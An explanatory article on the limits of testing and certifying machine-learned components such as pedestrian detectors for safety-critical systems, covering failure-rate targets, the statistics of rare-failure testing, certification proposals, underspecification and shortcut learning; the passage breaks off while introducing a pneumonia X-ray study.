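# The limits of machine learning reliability and what safety standards can require

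## What safety certification asks for, and why learned systems are hard to certify

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A learned component is a part of a larger system made this way, usually a neural network, such as the part of a car that picks out pedestrians in a camera image or the part of a scanner that marks a possible tumour. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require over a stated time and under stated conditions. Aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial machines can kill people when they fail, so the law generally requires their makers to show that failures are rare and understood. Much of the evidence for this is hard to produce for learned components, and some of it is impossible to produce.

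Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can harm people, property or the environment. No such system is perfectly safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report, defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which differs between a commercial airliner and the same aircraft in military use. Engineering based on this idea has a very good record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

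### From hazard to test

The usual route to approval begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm. Next comes risk assessment, in which they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They then choose safeguards, write checkable safety requirements, and design and build the system. Verification is the check that the system meets its specification, and validation is the check that the specification serves the intended purpose. In many sectors an outside body certifies the result, and the maker keeps monitoring the product in use. Engineers draw the development part of this process as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the bottom, and tests up the right arm. Each level of testing is matched to the requirements at the same height.

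*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the early phase of ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, to ordinary hydraulic brakes with electronic antilock, traction and stability control. One of the nine hazards it lists is a car that does not respond to the brakes at all. The paper grades this hazard for a driver who brakes hard at 40 to 100 km/h in heavy traffic. Severity (fatal injuries) and exposure (drivers may spend more than a tenth of their time in such situations) both get the highest grade, and the driver can do little or nothing to regain control. Together, the grades for severity, exposure and controllability give the hazard an "automotive safety integrity level" of D, the strictest of four.

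The hazard leads to a safety goal, which is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. That goal leads to requirements on individual parts. The whole system has 198 of them, including eight for the sensors that measure how fast each wheel turns. These sensors matter because the antilock function releases the brake on a wheel that seems to be locking, and a false reading can make it keep releasing a brake that the driver needs. One requirement is therefore that the system detect any single hardware fault in a wheel-speed sensor that would violate a safety goal, and deal with it within a fixed time, typically 150 to 250 milliseconds. Another requires the controller to switch off antilock and traction control and light an amber warning. The hydraulic path from pedal to wheel still works.

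For the last step in the chain, Becker and colleagues propose a test in which a car travels at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic on a moderate bend and the driver brakes hard. The testers short-circuit the sensor, swap the left and right connections, or expose the wiring to electromagnetic interference. The car passes if the controller detects the fault, still delivers enough braking, moves to a safe state and alerts the driver.

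This involves more judgement than the numbering suggests. The analysts could not agree how well a driver would control a car that accelerates unintentionally, and many thresholds in the requirements are marked "to be determined", for the manufacturer to fill in. Still, anyone can trace the test with the short-circuited sensor back, step by step, to the accident it is meant to prevent.

### How engineers train and test a neural network

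Suppose the car should also brake by itself for pedestrians. To make the detector, engineers collect a great many images, and people draw a box round each pedestrian and attach a label. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of adjusting them to make a "loss" as small as possible. In the simplest form the loss is an average over the training examples:

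L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n images and yᵢ is its correct label. The network's output with parameters θ is f_θ(xᵢ), and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between output and label. An algorithm changes θ in small steps, each meant to lower L.

The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss in training would not guarantee zero loss on new images. So engineers hold back some labelled images, run the trained network on them and count the errors. The resulting score estimates how well the network will perform on similar images. It may not hold under distribution shift, when the images encountered in use differ from those used in training and testing.

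The National Academies committee writes that the specification for each learned component "is a set of training examples" rather than a written functional specification. No engineer in this process wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, because nobody knows how to define a person in a picture as a property of several million pixel values. The specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible reading from the other sensors. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known cases should get an answer between their labels.

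The data can also specify something nobody intended. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The network conformed to its examples, in which bears and snow appeared together, so this was not a bug.

Conventional software has a milder form of the same problem. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates the requirement, which describes a need in the world, from the specification, which describes the behaviour of a machine, and considers it particularly hard to establish that the two match. Shaw also observes that engineers validate data less often than code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file, which is data rather than code, and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The problem is much greater for a learned component, because its data set serves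 as the specification.

### Where the approval chain breaks

An engineer can split the braking goal into requirements on sensors, wiring and power supply, and check each one separately. For a learned system, a maker can still write a requirement at the top of the chain, such as "detect every pedestrian within 80 metres", but it does not split into statements about the network's parameters, so the lower-level tests have nothing to trace back to.

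Inspection also fails for large networks. Reviewers can read conventional code and analyse it with automated tools. They can see that a large network extracts useful features from images, but according to the National Academies they cannot inspect its internals to find the gaps in what it has learned.

The braking analysis covers faults such as a short circuit, a lost signal or a mistake in the program. But a network can miss a pedestrian while every part of the system works exactly as built, because some rate of error is a normal product of training. Car makers have a standard for such hazards, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", which applies to systems that run as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities. It does not supply the missing specification.

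The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on airplane systems, accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for systems with complex functions. Makers may instead use "development assurance", in which they define all the requirements, validate that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This approach avoids the limits of testing by relying on detailed written requirements. Learned components lack requirements of that kind, so their makers have to rely on testing despite its limits.

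### How rare failures have to be

The FAA limits how often a failure may occur based on the failure's consequences. These limits are order-of-magnitude averages per flight hour.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
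| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one failure in a billion flight hours. At that rate, the FAA does not expect the event to happen during the whole operational life of all airplanes of that type. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Other sectors set similar targets. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and less than 10⁻⁷ per year for a British nuclear reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people.

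Learned vision falls far short of such figures. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) gives the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a network names the object in a photograph, as close to 91 per cent, which means the best network's first guess was wrong for about one image in eleven. The National Academies committee treats a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet as excellent (presumably by a more lenient measure), compares it with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and concludes that statistical learning alone can hardly close the gap.

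The two figures are hard to compare directly because one is a rate of errors per image and the other a rate of failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour. At a 5 per cent error rate, 5,400 of those images would be misread, but this would not mean 5,400 crashes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through the case of a stopped car in the road ahead. Software that tracks objects already detected loses the car only after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses then lead to a collision. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 5 per cent, fourteen in a row would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, far lower than any regulator requires.

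Misses in successive images are not independent, because the fog, low sun or oddly shaped trailer that causes one is still there a thirtieth of a second later. The per-image error rate therefore can't show whether the car is safe. A certifier needs to know how often long runs of misses occur on real roads, which an ImageNet score doesn't measure.

### Fixing the result or fixing the process

Regulators can write an obligation as a performance standard or a process standard. A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the maker. For example, FMVSS 135, the US standard for car brakes, sets stopping distances, including for cars with a failed antilock function, brake booster or hydraulic circuit. A process standard sets how the maker must develop, test, document and monitor the product, without fixing the result. ISO 26262 is a process standard, under which following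 the recommendations counts as reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes it as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how to reach them, and draws its case studies from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The FAA's guidance combines the two kinds of standard, with a numerical target for failures and development assurance for design mistakes.

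For AI in general, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour the process approach in *Leashes, not guardrails*, mainly because AI products vary too much in construction and use, and change too fast, for uniform design rules or performance tests to fit them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a performance standard requires a regulator who can clearly specify the desired outcome.

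Neither objection applies strongly to a narrow product. Coglianese and Crum themselves think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other brakes. That test is reasonable but incomplete, because stopping distance measures what happens after the decision to brake, and the learned component makes that decision. A regulator can easily state what the component should do (brake for people, not for shadows) but will find it much harder to establish that a product does this often enough.

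### The operating domain, the safety case and the 2025 verdict

Makers can make the task smaller by restricting where the system may run. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work, for example only on motorways in daylight and good weather. Within that domain, the maker can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. The format suits learned components because it can combine many kinds of evidence, but it cannot make weak evidence stronger.

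The system must also be able to recognise when it is outside its domain. A car approved for clear weather has to detect fog, and the National Academies committee warns that if it does so with a camera and a learned component, that detection will make errors too. A learned component may also fail well inside the approved domain, under conditions that nobody has identified. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call the boundary between where learned perception works and where it does not "poorly characterized", unlike that of traditional sensors.

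The National Academies committee's overall conclusion, in Finding 3-8, is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It gives two connected reasons: the statistical assumptions behind these components "discount rare events", and nobody can guarantee that a component will perform equally well in every condition it may meet. The loss L is an average, so a situation that makes up one image in 10,000 hardly affects it. If images of a child stepping out from behind a van were that rare, a network could misread all of them and still score 99.99 per cent, so a high score is weak evidence of safety.

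As a remedy, the committee wants components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. Engineers would divide the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect training data to match. A separate team would gather its own test data. This would restore something like a written requirement, but the remedy would be incomplete. The committee also finds (Finding 3-7) that the method assumes the training data vary in all the important ways, which nobody can check before deployment.

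The verdict applies to components, and a system can be safer than its parts. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again, and the committee expects designers to build in such caution. Miao and colleagues tested a related idea in simulated cruise-control systems that used learned detectors for vehicles and lanes. In 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety condition, they added a correction based on an advance calculation of how wrong the detectors might be. The corrected system stayed safe in 73 per cent of the scenarios, and trips took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 27 per cent, the detectors' errors did not fully match the advance calculation, and the correction could not prevent the violation.

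## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

Makers of learned components have to rely on testing, and statistics sets a minimum on how much testing a claim about rare failures needs. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other trials. A trial could be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a single image. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the failure probability is below p, a tester runs enough trials that a system as bad as p would very probably have failed at least once. "Very probably" usually means 95 per cent, which leaves a chance α = 0.05 that a bad system passes by luck:

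(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the number of failure-free trials is

n ≈ 3/p

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more trials. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is about (1 + np)e^(−np), which drops to 5 per cent when np reaches 4.74, so the test must be 58 per cent longer than one with no failures. Two failures raise the requirement to 6.3/p trials.

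| Claimed failure probability | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per trial | 299 | 473 |
| 10⁻⁴ per trial | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (some 340,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (some 540,000 years) |

The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A tester who plans to allow none, but extends the test to 4.74/p after seeing one, would pass a system with a failure rate of p about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

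Systems that meet the claim can also fail this test. A system with half the permitted failure rate completes 3/p trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74 per cent of the time. A maker who wants to pass therefore needs a system that fails much less often than the claim permits.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford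 more than ten copies.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this by extrapolating. Software improves as programmers find and fix bugs, so a model of the improvement might predict when the program will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

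Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns from debugging diminish. Frequent faults show up first, so programmers remove them first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000, and an observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to give it an even chance of running a billion more.

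They did not think the aviation target absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software meets the target. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring it, and liked neither. Aviation in effect took the second for conventional software. As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, aviation guidelines by design set no failure-rate target for software and rely on development assurance instead.

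*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, contains the best-known calculation for cars. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula requires self-driving cars to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance that the test succeeds if the claim is true, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

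Less severe harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be evidence that a fleet does at least as well. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet could drive that far in two months. Large robotaxi fleets can now gather far more mileage than that fleet, but they do so while carrying passengers, after they have been allowed on the road.

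### What the arithmetic assumes

A network with fixed parameters always gives the same answer to the same input, so it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. The chance element comes from the world, which supplies the inputs. Pai writes the failure probability as

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

where x runs over all possible inputs, Pr(x) is how often each occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The first factor belongs to the network and the second to the place where people use it. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 hours of heavy rain and never otherwise. In a city where it rains heavily 1 per cent of the time, its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. In a city where it rains heavily 20 per cent of the time, the same car fails twenty times as often. Test results carry over only if the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in use,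 and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

A good overall failure rate can also hide situations in which a system is dangerous. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore splits the operating domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and keeps a separate record for each combination. For a detector of people and vehicles in road images, this exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate concealed. But three conditions with two values each make eight combinations, and showing the same failure rate in every one takes eight times as many trials.

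The trials must also be independent. Salako, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), considers independence a reasonable assumption when the system is called on rarely and both it and its surroundings effectively "reset" between uses. That may be true of an emergency shutdown system in a power station, but not of a car's camera in fog. Salako and Zhao, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), replace the single failure probability with two, one of which applies just after a failure. They find that an assessor who wrongly assumes independence can make dangerously optimistic claims.

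Testers also have to recognise failures when they occur. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. To judge whether it was needed, engineers must reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on how they model other drivers. Logs often record only that a failure occurred, not whether the monitor missed a danger or reacted when there was none. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who use such coarse logs can make claims that are too favourable, even when they try to be cautious.

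Finally, the formula applies only to a system that does not change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts road tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Even a small fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Retraining a network is a bigger change, since it can adjust every parameter and so alter the response to any input. If a maker updates its cars every month, Kalra and Paddock's fleet covers 1.8 million miles per version, less than 1 per cent of the 275 million it needs. The maker must restart the count with each update unless it can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

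### Starting from prior evidence

The formula 3/p does not use anything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge as a prior belief, which it updates with the test data. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of that distribution. Assessors can rarely justify so much detail, but they may be able to defend something simpler, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε.

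Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, build on this with conservative Bayesian inference. The method considers every prior distribution that fits the stated belief and uses the one least favourable to the claim. Call the prior confidence θ. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p, the limit the maker wants to claim. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in the claim after n trials:

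c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For small rates, solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and ε to a hundredth of that. With c = 0.95, the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles if θ = 0.9, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if θ = 0.1.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the prior. At θ = 0.95 the logarithm is zero and the car needs no test, because an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure that it is a hundred times safer than a human is at least as sure that it matches one. The 90 per cent therefore needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system with no learned parts, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify it by conventional means. A good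 track record with the same development method is much weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). It takes eight successes to reach 0.9, and each product must have been shown to meet the goal.

A single fatality reverses the advantage. For a stricter limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, the formula above gives about 186 million miles if there are no deaths and θ is 0.9. After one death, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles, more than three times the 1.15 billion that Zhao and colleagues calculate for a Bayesian who starts with all failure rates equally likely. This is because, in the worst case, a car that met the goal would be almost perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

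The same method can also show how much testing an update needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. At 80 per cent confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the assessor started with a strong argument that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker argument that the new one is probably no worse.

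### Simulation, redundancy and smaller targets

Testers can also create rare events instead of waiting for them. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 hours of driving. Testers would need 30 million hours on the road to show that the car hits such a child less than once in 10 million hours. In a simulator, engineers can stage the event in every run. If the car completes 3,000 independent runs without hitting the child, its failure probability in this situation is below 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying that by the frequency of the situation, 10⁻⁴ per hour, gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

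Importance sampling is a more general version. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution q that contains many dangerous ones, and correct for this by weighting each failure by f(x)/q(x), where f(x) is how often scenario x occurs on real roads. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1_fail(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This needs fewer runs only because f adds information that the runs do not provide. If children step out ten times as often as the engineers believe, the real risk is ten times the estimate. The simulated camera images must also cause the same mistakes as real ones, and the sum leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The second figure is 36 times what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but simulated miles can stand in for real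 ones only if the simulator is accurate in all these respects.

Some systems can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run ten a second, a test to their aviation target would take about 16 days. For a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second in service, the same calculation gives over a million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case. He thinks standards are unlikely to make measurement an explicit objective because it is not practical in every case, and that makers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

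Redundancy could reduce the required testing by much more. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, so that the system fails only when two or more are wrong at once. If each program fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, using components whose own failure rates can feasibly be tested. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

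Experiments have contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of images are hard, and each of two detectors misses 10 per cent of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each has an overall miss rate of 10⁻³, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same image at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The actual rate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, even if neither detector influences the other. A maker can't easily test for the problem either, because if joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing will most likely show none.

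The fourth approach is to require less reliability from the learned component. Pai analyzes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are still expected to watch for signs themselves, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because a flight passes two such signs on average. If that figure is read as the permitted chance of missing one sign, it could feasibly be tested with about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

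The pilot makes this feasible. If the network steered the aircraft alone and a mistake could destroy it, the target would again be near 10⁻⁹. The allocation also depends on the pilot and the network rarely missing the same sign, but fog can hide a sign from both.

### Certifying a failure rate with a statistical tool

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to certify neural networks against a numerical limit. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets two quantities. The first is δ, the highest acceptable failure probability. Levy and Perl consider this a value judgement that engineers should not make alone, and they note that no major jurisdiction has yet made it. The second quantity, ε, here describes the input variations the network must tolerate, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise.

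In the second stage, the developer measures whether the network meets the limit. A tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) takes one image and makes many copies, each randomly altered by no more than ε. For each copy, the network gives every possible answer a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score given to a wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if necessary, rescales them to fit. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration raises a wrong answer's score above a set threshold.

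A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, such as images with pedestrians, and averages the results. It adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The network is certified if the average plus the margin is at most δ. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals, so an outside body can repeat it, including after every update.

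Separating the two stages improves on a vague duty to be "robust", because anyone can check the result against a number fixed in advance. But gRoMA uses only images that the network already classified correctly, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty in clear images could still pass. The tool measures how stable correct answers are when the image changes slightly, but a certifier also needs to know how often the network's answers are correct.

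The proposed target is a bigger problem. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an emergency braking system and set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour. They present this as a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate, and state that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size without working it out. For a margin t and 99 per cent confidence, the inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2t²) ≈ 2.3/t²

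With t = 10⁻⁹ this comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. A sharper inequality would reduce this number, but if the network fails completely on one image in a billion, a random sample must still contain 4.6 billion images to have a 99 per cent chance of including one of them. This is the familiar formula with 4.6 in place of 3. The example also compares an hourly limit with a probability per altered image, without stating how to convert between them.

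RoMA's bell curve does not remove the difficulty. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data, so the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape in a region nobody has observed. Levy and Perl cite errors under 1 per cent compared with exact calculations on small networks, and in a test with misspelt text the error was 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy is impressive for a failure rate of 5 per cent, but the error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

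The certificate does not cover inputs outside ε. If the authority listed glare, scratches and noise, the certificate excludes snow, kinds of vehicle that did not exist at the time of the test, and deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when conditions have left the certified domain and brings the car to a safe stop. Someone would also have to measure the monitor's own error rate.

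They also expect developers who fail the test to retrain the network and try again. Each attempt gives a bad network up to a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance of at least one such pass in twenty independent attempts could be as high as 18 per cent. A regulator could limit this risk by counting attempts and requiring new test images each time.

The method is much more practical for modest targets. For a margin of one in 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images, few enough that a maker could collect a new set for every major update.

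## Why a good test score may not carry over to use

Makers usually take their test images at random from the same collection as the training images, so even a test on 23,000 images shares that collection's peculiarities. Systems often perform worse in use than on such tests, for two reasons. First, several rules may fit the data equally well, and training can produce one that fails elsewhere. Second, a rule that works in the conditions where engineers collected the data may fail when those conditions change.

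### Many models fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. It is 0.2 per day if β = 1.2 and D = 1, and also if β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the early data, and which one a fitting algorithm returns depends on where it started. But the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5 per cent of the population infected at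 once, and the second with about 48 per cent.

A neural network has millions of such parameters, and training starts them at random values set by an arbitrary number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some inputs were ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and others came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The researchers did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection.

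| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. The standard score was not a useful predictor of which copies would do well on damaged images, and a copy that did well with one kind of damage did not reliably do well with another. Copies with the same score also made different mistakes. On average, two of them gave different answers for 16 per cent of the standard images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

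The table also gives some evidence that scale helps. Between the standard test and ObjectNet, ResNet-50 lost 50 percentage points, while the larger BiT lost 34. Scale did less to make performance predictable. With altered contrast, the BiT copies differed from one another about twenty times as much as on the standard test, although they shared the same pre-trained network and only the final stage of training varied. These networks date from 2020 and are small by current standards, so the figures are better evidence that scale helps than of how large the drop is now.

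D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a network for skin conditions. For one skin type, accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers had checked four types and called the result exploratory.

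Their most detailed case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions on data from a set of 703,782 patients, and all scored about the same on the standard test. Then they altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes had no effect on the patients' health, yet the scores fell, and by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. Hospitals take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test partly reflects what the doctors already suspect. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any timestamps did just as well on the standard test, so relying on timing had not improved performance there.

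A certifier can apply a stress-test result only to the trained network that was tested, not to the method that produced it. If a maker runs the same program on the same data with a new random seed, it gets a different network, and nobody knows how that network handles a new camera until someone tests it. Averaging the answers of many such networks may not solve the problem, because some of them may have learned bad rules.

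### Shortcuts that raise the score

In shortcut learning, a network relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but not always elsewhere, like the snow behind the bears. Sometimes the seed determines whether a network learns a shortcut. But a shortcut can also raise the test score, and then training favours it whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse.

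*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how far a shortcut can inflate a score. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

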